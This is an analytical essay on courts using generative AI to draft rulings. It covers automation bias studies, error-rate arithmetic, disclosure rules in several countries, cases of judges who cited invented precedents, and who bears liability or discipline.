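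An unedited draft may simply be correct. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study of software that writes up consultations, had editing data for 960 notes. Doctors typically changed 9 percent of the words and left 14.9 percent of the notes untouched. One doctor changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words and another changed 69.3 percent. Without knowing which notes contained errors, nobody can tell which doctors were careless and which were fussy. A court that logged every change its judges made to drafts would have the same problem.

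The most common reason for not reading is probably lack of time. In Los Angeles, the average is four minutes for a 55-page file, or less than five seconds a page.

### Steered by the draft's conclusion

A judge may read every line of a draft, find no false statement and still award a different sum from the one she would have chosen alone. One cause is anchoring, the influence of the first number or conclusion a person sees on their later judgments. Judges are prone to it even without AI. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making*, a review of four professions, describes an experiment in which judges set damages for a serious injury. The average award was $1,249,000, but it was $882,000 among judges who had first ruled on a motion about whether the claim reached the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. That threshold had no bearing on how badly the plaintiff was hurt.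 A proposed award with two pages of plausible reasons seems likely to influence a judge at least as much.

Agudo and colleagues tested whether people's judgments depend on when they see an AI's assessment. They asked 150 people in Spain, not recruited as legal professionals, to rate a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low in three cases, each with seven witness statements. A fictitious AI system also assessed each case, and its assessment contradicted the witnesses in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the other group judged it afterwards.

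| Participants who judged correctly | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgment in both cases where the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Response on seeing the AI's wrong assessment | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Judging first protected people from the AI's wrong advice only until they saw it. After they saw the AI's assessment, the gap between the groups shrank enough that it could be due to chance. People who judged first also missed the benefit of the AI's advice when it was right, at least in their initial judgment.

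Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the wrong assessment, while 58 gave the correct answer and 67 settled on "medium". This kind of steering would be hard to detect in a court. In the debt claim, a judge who would have awarded $6,000 might read a draft for $10,000, find it too harsh and award $8,000, believing that she had corrected it.

In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated guilt from 0 to 100 based on much clearer evidence. When the testimony indicated innocence but the AI wrongly suggested guilt, participants who saw the AI's suggestion before judging gave an average rating of 28, compared with 18 for those who judged first. Both averages were below the midpoint, so when the evidence was strong, the wrong advice made people less confident more than it changed their minds.

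Expertise reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a test in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. A real product that made so many errors would probably lose its users' trust, so the falls may be smaller in practice. Even so, the results make it hard to assume that experience will protect a judge from accepting a machine's errors.

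Some judges already decide the case before AI drafts the ruling. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), a federal district judge in Texas named Rodriguez sometimes does this in areas of law he knows well. Unlike the participants in Spain, he does not face a contrary opinion from the machine, because the draft follows his instructions. This avoids anchoring on the machine's answer, but it could still entrench a mistaken first view, the danger Liu and Li saw in Shenzhen. A judge could reduce that danger by also asking for the best argument against her result.

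### Review designs that catch more errors

Human review can work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. These errors may be easier to catch than a language model's, because a misheard word often makes a sentence absurd, while a language model's mistakes usually read smoothly. But reviewers catch some of these too. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors deleted it, and the least experienced left it in.

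The same audit found six omissions, but 58 percent of the notes that the doctors had written by hand lacked the same items. So some omissions reflect a reasonable view that a detail is unimportant, and a fair test of a machine draft should compare its omissions with those people make when they write alone.

Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, whereas evidence that users could check for themselves reduced over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. A draft judgment consists largely of explanation, which may make it more persuasive without making it easier to check. Links to the source documents are the obvious remedy, and Rio de Janeiro's ASSIS already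 provides them. The Los Angeles experiment did not isolate the effect of such links, because no group used the assistant without them.

Highlighting may be more useful than summarising. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of a legal complaint cut working time by 30 percent with no measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps the full text, so the reader can see what the software did not mark.

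To catch an omission, a judge needs something outside the draft to compare it with. In Los Angeles both groups worked from a checklist of requirements, and even the students without AI rejected more defective claims than the court had. They also had more time, so the checklist may not be the only reason. But a question such as "Has the creditor proved the date of the last payment?" draws attention to a gap that a reader of a fluent draft would pass over. A court could give the judge in the debt claim a list of every document filed, marking those that the draft never mentions. The receipt would then be marked even if the software had failed to read it.

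Recording a provisional view before opening the draft also has some support. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people forecast whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made a forecast, saw the algorithm's and then forecast again were more accurate than those who saw the algorithm's forecast first or never saw it. This result is more favorable to the judge-first order than the Spanish results, but the two experiments used different tasks and scales. Nobody has yet tested this order on judges reviewing full draft rulings.

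Better drafts can save work without improving review. Researchers quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warn that poor drafts turn a doctor into an "AI janitor". They found that adapting the software to how each doctor writes raised accuracy by 33 percent and cut editing by 26 percent. A judge would find a draft in her own style pleasant to work with, but she might find it harder to read critically.

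### How many errors survive review

Whether machine drafting leads to more wrong rulings depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how many of the errors reviewers catch. Suppose that a share *e* of drafts contains a material error, meaning one that could change the outcome, and that review catches a share *d* of those errors and adds none. The share of signed rulings that are wrong is then:

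e × (1 − d)

In this example with invented numbers, a court produces 1,000 drafts, 5 percent of them with a material error. Its judges catch 60 percent of the errors, so 20 of the 50 bad drafts pass review. Encouraged by the time saved, the court raises its output to 3,000 drafts. The judges now have less time for each draft and catch only 40 percent of the errors, so 90 of the 150 bad drafts pass review. The court produces three times as many rulings as before, but 4.5 times as many wrong ones.

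The comparison with judges who write alone requires a third number, their own error rate, *b*. Machine drafting does no worse than they do if e × (1 − d) is at most b, which means:

d ≥ 1 − b/e

If judges writing alone make a material error in 3 percent of cases, review must catch at least 1 − 3/5, or 40 percent, of the errors in the drafts to match them. The court with 1,000 drafts does better, with 20 wrong rulings where judges alone would have produced 30. The court with 3,000 drafts matches the judges' error rate. If it caught only a third of the errors, as Biro's doctors did, its error rate would be slightly higher, at 3.3 percent.

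The formula assumes that the catch rate doesn't depend on the quality of the drafts, which is doubtful. Suppose the software improves until only 2 percent of drafts are wrong, and the judges, who now rarely find anything, stop checking. Of 1,000 rulings, 20 would be wrong, the same as before the improvement. That is still fewer than the 30 from judges working alone, so a court could use these numbers to defend signing good drafts unread. Whether the court should do so depends on what it owes litigants besides a low error rate.

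Review can also add errors. The unassisted students in Los Angeles rejected 18 percent of the claims that had no fatal defect, and a judge may likewise strike out a correct finding. Material errors differ in how serious they are and how easy they are to catch. A judge might find nine out of ten invented precedents but almost none of the missing receipts, and a borrower with a receipt would then learn very little from an average catch rate.

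Machine drafts may also be more likely than human ones to repeat the same error across cases. If one judge misunderstands the limitation period for debts, only her own cases are affected, but if a court's drafting tool applies the wrong period, the mistake may appear in every draft where the period matters. One alert reviewer could then expose the problem for the whole court, but without one, the court could repeat it thousands of times. The formula also leaves out steering, because an award of $8,000 that should have been $6,000 may not look like an error to anyone. And it leaves out the benefit to the 2,000 extra people whose cases the faster court decides.

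A court could estimate its own catch rate using Biro and colleagues' method. It would give judges practice drafts with known errors, including omissions, allow them their usual time, and count the errors they catch.

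## Can the parties find out how the decision was written?

Even if a court measured how often its judges catch errors on average, it could not tell the borrower in the debt claim whether his own judge noticed that the draft left out his receipt. He would need to know what the software produced and what the judge did with it, and in most countries nobody has to tell him. A few judges have volunteered such information, and Portugal's judicial council now recommends that judges disclose the use of AI in every ruling written with it, but that disclosure alone would not show how the judge worked.

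### What a party loses when the draft stays hidden

The right to a hearing means the right to be heard by the person who decides. Suppose the two lawyers argue for an hour about the receipt, and the judge then signs a draft that the software generated from the written file the day before. The borrower's lawyer was able to argue his case, but the argument had no effect on the decision. If the borrower had known about the draft, he might have asked the judge to look at the receipt during the hearing.

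Parties also have a right to comment on material that may affect the outcome. In Dutch civil procedure, this covers everything that comes to the judge's attention. Beekhof and de Kluiver (2026), lawyers on the staff of a Dutch court, apply the rule to language models in *AI en rechtspraak*. In their example, a buyer sues over a defective car, and the file shows that the car went to a garage several times. A model analysing the file may present it as established that the buyer complained to the seller in time, because cases of this kind usually include that fact. Neither party has alleged it, and a Dutch judge may not add facts of her own unless they are common knowledge. Beekhof and de Kluiver add that AI output can affect how a judge reads the file even if she never cites it, and that the parties cannot respond to an influence they do not know about.

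This argument can be taken too far, because parties do not normally see a clerk's memo or the judge's notes, and an accurate software summary of the file is much like these. The right to comment matters most when the software adds something from outside the file, but nobody outside the judge's chambers can tell when that has happened.

### When the reasons describe something the judge never saw

Generated text can meet the European duty to answer the parties' decisive arguments. Hendrickx (2024), in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?*, concludes that generative AI can both strengthen and weaken the legitimacy that reasons are supposed to give a ruling. A clear draft that deals with every argument may serve the borrower better than three hurried lines from an overworked judge. Even without AI, the published reasons sometimes differ from what persuaded the judge,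 since many judges presumably reach a result first and build the argument afterwards.

But judgments also report what the judge observed, as in "The borrower was evasive when asked about the cash." If the software wrote that sentence from a transcript and the judge had no such impression, the sentence is false, however plausible it sounds. Appeal courts seldom disturb such findings because the trial judge watched the witness and they did not. The borrower would then lose his appeal because the court deferred to an observation that nobody made. Chubut's highest court was right that a reader can test an argument without knowing who wrote it, but that does not apply to a report of the judge's own impressions.

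### How a British tax judge disclosed his use of Copilot

The First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) is a good example of voluntary disclosure. The taxpayers in eleven appeals, with about £15 million at stake, wanted the tax authority, HMRC, to hand over five categories of documents. The appeals concerned schemes that used trusts in New Zealand and Mauritius. Judge Christopher McNall granted the application in part, then added a section that began, "I have used AI in the production of this decision."

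The judge thought the application suited the tool because it was a self-contained procedural question that both sides had agreed he could decide on paper. Their positions were entirely in their written submissions and the other material before him. He had heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. He used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which judges access through their official accounts and which keeps their entries private. He used it "principally" to summarise the documents, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use it for legal research. He wrote that the weighing of the arguments and the terms of the order were "entirely mine".

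McNall noted that judges have no general obligation to describe their preparatory work. He also cited a higher tribunal's standard from Medpro Healthcare v HMRC: a fair reading of the decision must make clear that the judge exercised independent judgment. His decision comfortably meets that standard. He narrowed the taxpayers' request for correspondence instead of accepting either side's position, and he gave several reasons for refusing them HMRC's internal papers. The standard is more open to doubt, because it relies on the text for evidence of the judge's thinking, and a language model can now write a decision that takes a sensible position between the two sides.

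The disclosure also has gaps. "Principally" leaves room for uses that McNall did not describe. He did not say how he checked the summaries, whether he read the submissions before or after them, or whether any of the summaries' wording went into the decision. In *Use of AI in the Tribunal*, a barrister's comment on the case, McGurk (2025) expects litigants to argue that they are entitled to see such summaries and learn how the judge verified them.

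McNall was unwilling to rely on HMRC's assurance that it had searched properly for the documents. He ordered a new search and remarked that an assertion in a submission "is not evidence". A sceptical taxpayer could respond in the same way to McNall's own assurance about the summaries, though the comparison is a little unfair because HMRC had a stake in the result and he had none. The parties could also check his account of their arguments against their own submissions. If a summary had dropped a point, the side that made it would probably have noticed.

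### Solar panels and ChatGPT in Gelderland

A Dutch judge had used a chatbot very differently a year earlier. In June 2024 the district court of Gelderland ruled on a dispute between two neighbours, one of whom said that the extra storey on the other's house had made his solar panels 77 percent less profitable. To estimate the damages, the judge put the average life of a panel from 2009 at between 25 and 30 years, "partly on the basis of ChatGPT", and settled on 27.5 (ruling translated by DutchNews.nl, 2024). According to *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* (van Duin and Rietveld, 2025), the judge also relied partly on ChatGPT for the price of electricity and for a finding that damaged insulation could not be reused.

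McNall's tool condensed what the parties had already written, whereas ChatGPT gave the Dutch judge new facts. The neighbours had opposite interests in those facts, because a longer life for the panels means more years of lost electricity. One had reason to argue for 30 years and the other for 25. Van Duin and Rietveld do not say outright whether the judge showed the neighbours the figures before ruling. They agree with another commentator that the figures were not common knowledge, so if the neighbours did not see them, they were denied their right to comment.

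The ruling does not identify the prompt, the version of ChatGPT, or any other source the judge used to check the answers, and ChatGPT could not search the internet at the time. Van Duin and Rietveld therefore reject some Dutch commentators' comparison of the judge to someone who looks something up on Google. Those commentators found the practice acceptable as long as the parties could debate the result. In Van Duin and Rietveld's view, asking the parties to comment would have meant asking about a figure with no traceable basis.

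They are right that a hearing does not turn such a figure into evidence, but they underrate what a hearing could have achieved. A party can challenge a number without knowing where it came from. Either neighbour could have produced the manufacturer's warranty or an installer's estimate, which would have given the judge a real source to rely on.

In both cases the parties learned about the tool from the ruling itself. That was early enough for McNall's summaries, because a taxpayer could still use the information in an appeal. But parties have a right to comment on figures before the decision, so the disclosure in the solar panel case came too late unless the judge had raised the figures earlier.

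The Dutch courts introduced their own model, RechtspraakGPT, in December 2025. Beekhof and de Kluiver report that judges and court lawyers may not use it to analyse individual case files or draft rulings, because it does not yet meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They expect meeting those requirements to take at least five more years. Disclosure is unnecessary as long as everyone obeys the ban, but a judge who breaks it has good reason not to tell the parties.

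### Which countries require disclosure

Portugal comes closest to a general duty to disclose AI use. The CSM, the council for the country's ordinary courts, approved its *Recomendações no uso de inteligência artificial* (2026) on 8 April 2026. Under these recommendations, a judge who uses AI in judicial work should say so expressly in the order or judgment. The council's stock sentence, in translation, describes the decision as "produced with the aid of an AI system" in accordance with the recommendations and "fully reviewed by the signatory".

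The document is firmly worded, but it only makes recommendations. It names no penalty for silence and does not make disclosure a condition of a valid ruling. The judge does not have to name the tool or identify the passages it wrote. The CSM wants the tools' operations to be traceable, but it presumes that they are for any tool it has supplied or approved, and it gives the parties no right to see the records. A litigant in Lisbon can therefore expect the judge to disclose the use of AI, but the recommendations give him no way to enforce this.

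Outside supervision is weak too. The CSM's *Proposta de deliberação* (2026), the February proposal for the recommendations, records that legislative efforts begun in 2018 and 2023 had failed to create a supervisor for the courts' data processing. The CSM's *Newsletter GATEP 10* (2025) pointed out that every judge's Microsoft account included Copilot, a year before the council recommended disclosing its use in rulings. The newsletter disclosed that Copilot had helped write its article on the AI Act.

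Colombia's guidelines forbid judges to conceal their use of AI, while England and Canada impose no general duty to disclose it. In Brazil, a recital in the national judicial council's resolution (CNJ, 2025) calls for transparency when generative AI helps to produce rulings, but only the internal log is compulsory. Court administrators can therefore learn that AI was used without the parties ever being told.

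Article 50 of the EU's AI Act may add little. It requires disclosure of AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which might include judgments, but it exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A court would point to the judge's signature as proof of both, even if the litigant's complaint is that the judge signed without reviewing anything. Article 86 will be more promising once the postponed rules for court tools apply, because it gives people adversely affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played.

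### What logs and saved drafts could show

In *Trazabilidad, validación humana y uso defendible de inteligencia artificial y agentes* (2026), Peralta, an Argentine consultant on AI in law, makes the general case for keeping records. He argues that a legal text can be free of gross errors and still come from a defective process if nobody can explain what the tool was for, what material it received and what the human checked before adopting the result. He asks only for enough information to reconstruct and justify the tool's use, not for an account of the model's inner workings. He writes mainly about lawyers, but the argument is at least as strong for judges, because their decisions bind people who never chose them.

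A court could keep several kinds of record, and each would answer a different question about the debt claim.

| Record | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in the ruling | The judge used a tool, and for which task | Whether the statement is accurate |
| List of documents the tool read | The receipt never reached the software | Whether the judge read the receipt herself |
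| Log of prompts, with times | She asked for the reasoning before choosing a result | What she had already decided but not typed |
| Comparison of draft and final text | She struck out a finding of forgery | Whether she checked the passages she left alone |

The list of documents may be the most useful for the burden it imposes. It would show the borrower the most dangerous omission, a receipt that the software could not read, and would reveal nothing about the judge's thinking. The comparison of texts is harder to interpret because the experiments with doctors showed that edits are a poor guide to how carefully someone checked.

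Colombia's Constitutional Court found that the same prompt can produce different outputs, so a court would have to save the outputs as well as the prompts. The system should also save each version automatically, because a judge who reconstructs the process months later can rely only on her memory.

### The objections to opening the record

The strongest objection to publishing prompts is that it would breach the secrecy of deliberation. A judge might type, "I don't believe the borrower, but the receipt looks genuine. How can both be true?" She is thinking aloud, as she might with a colleague, and would stop asking such questions if the losing side could read them. The objection has little force against publishing a list of documents or the time at which the software finished a draft. In their dispute over traceability, the two Chubut courts largely treated the judge's working process as a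 single thing to be disclosed or kept secret, but a court can release some of these records and withhold others.

Logging can also threaten judicial independence, depending on who holds the logs. An Ibero-American code of ethics on AI in the courts, published by Portugal's Supremo Tribunal de Justiça (2025), cites the need to record what the machines do and to monitor their use. The next recital affirms that judicial independence is absolutely inviolable. Those aims conflict if the officials who assess and promote judges can also see which judges depart from the software's suggestions. An appeal court could hold the prompts under seal and open them only when a party gives specific grounds for suspicion. But a party often cannot find such grounds without seeing some of the record, which is another reason to release the list of documents automatically.

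Losing parties might also use the records tactically. A lender with money and time could search a log for one careless prompt and appeal on that alone, while the borrower waits for the case to end. Judges who foresaw this might hide their use of AI or move to tools that keep no log. A court could reduce the problem by ruling that neither the use of AI nor its disclosure is in itself a ground of appeal. The lender would then have to show how the prompt might have affected the result. Some pointless appeals would remain, as they do under any rule that lets people challenge a judgment.

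Disclosure can also become boilerplate. Let R mean that the judge properly reviewed the draft, and S that the ruling contains the Portuguese stock sentence. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees the sentence should revise the odds of a proper review as follows:

P(R | S) / P(not R | S) = [P(R) / P(not R)] × [P(S | R) / P(S | not R)]

If every judge who uses AI adds the sentence, whether or not she has read the draft, the last fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. The reader learns that AI played a part, which may be a reason to look up the citations, but learns nothing about the judge's review. McNall's account is more informative because it commits him to specific claims. For example, an invented precedent in his decision would cast doubt on his statement that he had not used AI for legal research.

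### Why the known cases are a biased sample

The known cases are those that somebody happened to notice. Several of the earliest involved judges who had spoken openly about using AI. Hendrickx lists an English appeal judge, an Indian High Court judge and an American judge alongside the Colombian and Dutch ones. Even open use can go unnoticed for a while. The Gelderland court ruled in June 2024, but the text appeared online only in late July. According to Advocatie, the technology site Tweakers was the first to report it.

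Most of the later cases came to light through mistakes, such as the leftover line in Esquel and the invented authorities in Mississippi, Johannesburg, Mumbai and Quebec. Portugal's council tells judges to check the parties' filings for similar traces: invented rulings, foreign legislation, phrases unusual in European Portuguese and remnants of a chatbot's reply. Looking for such traces would not catch a judge who deletes the chatbot's opening line and checks the citations but never opens the case file, or one who signs an unread draft that contains no obvious error.

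The cases that come to light can give a misleading picture of how often judges sign machine-drafted rulings without reviewing them properly. Suppose, for illustration, that judges sign 1,000 machine-drafted rulings, 900 after a proper review and 100 without one. A visible trace of the machine survives in 5 of the unreviewed rulings and 1 of the reviewed ones. Five of the six rulings the public hears about were therefore unreviewed, compared with one in ten overall, so people may wrongly conclude that most judges who use AI do not read what they sign. They may also underestimate how many litigants are affected, because the other 95 unreviewed rulings remain undiscovered.

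Better software would make the known cases even less informative. If models invented fewer authorities, only 1 percent of unreviewed rulings might contain a trace. The number of rubber-stamped rulings could then double to 200 while the number exposed fell from five to two. So a year without scandals could mean either that judges had become more careful or that their mistakes had become harder to detect.

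Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also reach judges whom nobody has caught. Hendrickx cites a 2024 UNESCO survey, now out of date, in which 6 to 9 percent of judges from more than 90 countries reported using a chatbot for work daily or weekly. That is far more than the handful of rulings then known, although many of those judges may not have used it for drafting. But surveys depend on honest answers, and few judges would admit to signing a ruling unread. A court that kept its drafts and document lists could draw a random sample of signed rulings, including those nobody had appealed, and ask a second judge to compare them with the files.

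## Who answers for a wrong decision that a judge signed?

Suppose a spot check of signed rulings reveals that the judge in the debt claim ordered the borrower to pay $10,000 based on a draft she never compared with the file. Nearly every set of court rules on AI makes her fully responsible for that order. This could mean that a higher court can correct it, that a disciplinary body can punish her, that someone must compensate the borrower, or that she has to explain publicly what happened. The borrower probably cares most about the correction and the money, but the judge has most to fear from discipline.

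### What the borrower can get back

An appeal is the borrower's best remedy. If it succeeds, he owes $6,000 instead of $10,000. He only has to show that the order was wrong, which is easier than proving that the judge was careless. But he may have to pay a lawyer to save that $4,000, while the judge risks little more than embarrassment. Once the deadline for appealing passes, the order normally stands.

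The borrower will rarely be able to sue the judge. In the United States, judges have absolute immunity from damages for their judicial acts, even when they sign something after very little review. In a leading case, Stump v. Sparkman (1978), a mother in Indiana had asked a judge to approve the sterilisation of her 15-year-old daughter. He signed the petition the same day, without holding a hearing, notifying the girl or appointing anyone to represent her. She learned that she had been sterilised only after she married. The Supreme Court held that she could not sue the judge, because a judge loses immunity only by acting in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". A judge who signs an unread draft in a debt claim is well within her jurisdiction. If she is a federal judge and the borrower sues the government instead, the government can also rely on her immunity.

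The usual defence of judicial immunity is that every case has a loser who might sue, and judges who feared lawsuits would decide cases to protect themselves. This argument is weaker for a judge who exercised no judgment of her own. But to make an exception for her, a court would have to investigate what she did before signing, which the secrecy of deliberation discourages.

In continental Europe, the State often answers in the judge's place. The CCJE's *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026), a survey by an advisory body of European judges, reports much the same rule in Portugal and Spain on civil liability for misusing AI. The injured person claims against the State, which can recover the money from the judge only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Signing an unread draft seems a clear example of gross negligence, but the injured person receives the same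 amount whether or not the State pursues the judge.

The State's liability is also narrow. Under Spanish law, the reversal of a ruling does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. In Portugal, a person claiming for judicial error must first get the harmful ruling overturned, so a borrower who missed the appeal deadline cannot claim damages instead. A borrower who appealed and won might still claim for losses the new ruling did not repair, such as the forced sale of his car.

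A borrower who has lost $4,000 is even less likely to get an explanation. Judge Wingate refused to give the parties in Mississippi one and explained himself only after a senator wrote to him, which a senator is unlikely to do for the borrower. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Senator Grassley also asked why Wingate and Neals had replaced their faulty rulings, which could look like an attempt to hide the mistakes. Both judges answered that leaving flawed opinions on the public docket would be wrong and that their clerks' offices still held the originals.

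### Judges disciplined over AI

The best-documented sanction comes from Spain. According to The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026), a judge on a provincial court put case files into ChatGPT and presented its draft to the other judges on his panel as his own analysis. He accidentally revealed this by leaving his questions and the chatbot's answers in the ruling.

apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the official who brings disciplinary charges accused the judge of evading his judicial function and proposed a 15-day suspension and a €501 fine. The public prosecutor's office saw no offence and wanted the case closed. The disciplinary commission of Spain's judicial council decided by a majority to fine him €1,000 for revealing case information outside official channels. It found that ChatGPT had helped him with his work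 but had not replaced him. Zol FM's *CGPJ multa a juez por usar ChatGPT en una sentencia* points out that the provision the commission applied does not mention AI.

The reports conflict on when the case was decided. The OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry dated 27 April, *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence* (2026), but apd.cat described the case as undecided on 16 May. The apd.cat article was probably out of date, because by the autumn a contributor to El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, a forum of Spanish legal experts, was treating the case as closed.

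The choice of charge matters more than the size of the fine. Investigators don't need to ask how a judge deliberated to establish whether he uploaded a file to an outside company. But if this judge had used an AI tool supplied by the courts, he would have disclosed nothing to an outsider, and the charge would not have applied even if he had signed the draft unread. The commission would then have had to consider the harder accusation that he had stopped judging. As courts replace public chatbots with their own systems, fewer cases of rubber-stamping will be punishable as breaches of confidentiality.

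| Judge | Conduct alleged or found | Body and charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial court judge, Spain | Gave case files to ChatGPT and left his questions in the ruling | Judicial council: disclosing case information | €1,000 fine |
| Lisbon appeal judges, Portugal | Suspected use of ChatGPT; invented laws and precedents | Judicial council: gross negligence, according to The Portugal Post | Proceedings opened; no sanction reported |
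| Federal judge in Acre, Brazil | Invented precedents from ChatGPT | National judicial council: inquiry into the ruling | Summoned to explain; no sanction reported |
| Trial judge in Esquel, Argentina | Left a chatbot's line in a conviction | Appeal chamber referred his conduct to the province's highest court | No sanction reported |
| Acting judge in Johannesburg, South Africa | Cited an invented case; AI use suspected but not established | An appeal judge referred him to the legal profession's regulator | No sanction reported |

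Portugal confirmed in its answers to the CCJE survey that its judicial council has opened proceedings against judges suspected of drafting judgments with tools such as ChatGPT. The OECD's *Portuguese Judge Disciplined for Using AI to Draft Court Ruling* (2025) reports that the council opened a process against judges of the Lisbon Court of Appeal after defence lawyers complained but, despite its title, does not report that any judge was disciplined.

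The news agency AFP reported in November 2023 that Brazil's national judicial council had given the judge in Acre 15 days to explain himself. He called the false precedents a mere mistake by an assistant and blamed judges' workload.

In Chubut, the province's highest court reversed the annulment, so discipline may be the only consequence left for the use of AI. In Johannesburg, the evidence of AI use remains indirect. Legalbrief reports that the father's lawyers ran the judgment through detection software, which rated it a high risk for "citation integrity". The rating supports the complaint about the citations but does not show who or what invented them.

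Discipline offers the borrower little. He can complain, and a sanction may deter other judges, but it does not reduce his debt. In the US federal courts, a chief judge can also dismiss a complaint that directly concerns the merits of a ruling, and an allegation that the judge misjudged the receipt probably does. An allegation that she never opened the file has a better chance, if he can find evidence for it.

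### Clerks, lawyers, administrations and suppliers

The judge is rarely the only person involved in a bad ruling. Judges Wingate and Neals traced their error-filled opinions to a clerk and an intern. The ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?* quotes Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, who says trial judges cannot write every first draft themselves, but "the judge is responsible for the final opinion".

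Lawyers often receive the formal penalty. In a Georgia woman's appeal of her murder conviction, the court sanctioned a prosecutor for AI-generated false citations that a lower court had repeated in a ruling (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026). The Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that a California appeal court fined a lawyer $5,000 for repeatedly citing invented cases in a dog custody dispute, and warned that judges must verify authorities before they sign. The commissioner who approved the order containing the false citations has since become a judge. Lawyers who cite false cases deserve sanctions, but litigants depend on whoever signs the ruling to catch the error.

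Court administrations choose the tools and largely determine how much work each judge has. Sweden told the CCJE that its national courts administration is responsible for designing and operating AI systems, while the courts and individual judges are responsible for using them. This division works well for isolated mistakes. But if the software cannot read handwritten receipts, one design fault will look like separate lapses by a hundred judges, and each borrower will appeal only the decision in his own case.

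In Spain, the judicial council could have to investigate problems it helped to cause. Its documentation centre runs an AI system for judges, and it told the CCJE that it was considering a pilot for drafting decisions in mass litigation. The council also disciplines judges. In October 2024 it asked to become the authority that supervises court AI under the EU's AI Act, according to its instruction in the official gazette (BOE, 2026). A bill before the Spanish parliament would give it that role. If one of its tools produced a bad draft, the council would have an interest in blaming the judge.

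Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the signing judge or the maker of the program should answer for errors. A litigant would struggle to hold the maker liable because he has no contract with the company, and it can argue that the judge's signature, not its draft, caused his loss. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a borrower ordered to pay $4,000 too much, whose loss is purely financial.

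A court administration is in a better position because it can set conditions before it buys. Italy's justice ministry did so with Microsoft's Copilot. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence* lists assurances that the data stays in Italy, that other customers' systems are kept separate and that no training takes place. These assurances protect confidentiality, but none covers how often a summary omits an important document. An administration could also ask the supplier for tested error rates and compensation if the product falls short of them.

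### Does the judge become a moral crumple zone?

In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, described a "moral crumple zone" in highly automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to a failure can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for it, despite having had little power to prevent it, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

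One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel went out when the system told a valve to close, although the valve had stuck open. Another is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a confusing situation, with little practice because automation normally did the flying. The crews made real mistakes in both cases, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and gave too little weight to the design that had made them likely.

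The comparison with judges has limits. The pilots had minutes to respond, while a judge can usually put a draft aside and read the case file. The draft has no effect until she signs it, and immunity protects her from most lawsuits. The Spanish judge chose to use ChatGPT, so his case is a poor example of someone being blamed for a system imposed on them.

Elish's argument applies best to a judge who may refuse the tool but must still decide her cases. The disciplinary commission that fined the Spanish judge €1,000 also punishes delay. According to apd.cat's *Tarragona*, the commission fined another judge €500 for late rulings, although his output had reached 318 percent of the official norm in the first quarter of 2025. The majority thought that excessive activity had led to poor organisation. Three dissenters wanted a €2,000 fine because, in their view, he knew that managing cases selectively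 was causing unjustified delays. In another case, decided by the Tribunal Constitucional (2026), the council had suspended a judge for three months for neglect or delay. According to the court's summary, the council imposed the penalty without weighing reasonable adjustments that might have reversed the situation in her court.

The circumstances of these cases differ too widely to show that delay is always punished more severely than careless use of AI. But delay appears in a court's statistics, while a judge who signs unread drafts may look efficient. If she falls behind, rubber-stamping can therefore be safer for her career than careful reading. An administration that created this pressure and then blamed only her for signing would be using her in much the way Elish described.

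Perich Sene and Sanchez Perez (2026), in *Inteligencia Artificial, Justicia y Estado de Derecho*, name a different danger, "moral outsourcing", and the dilution of responsibility for decisions. A judge may feel less responsible for a result that the software proposed. The two dangers can occur together, because she may take less care over a machine's draft and still receive all the blame if the decision is wrong.

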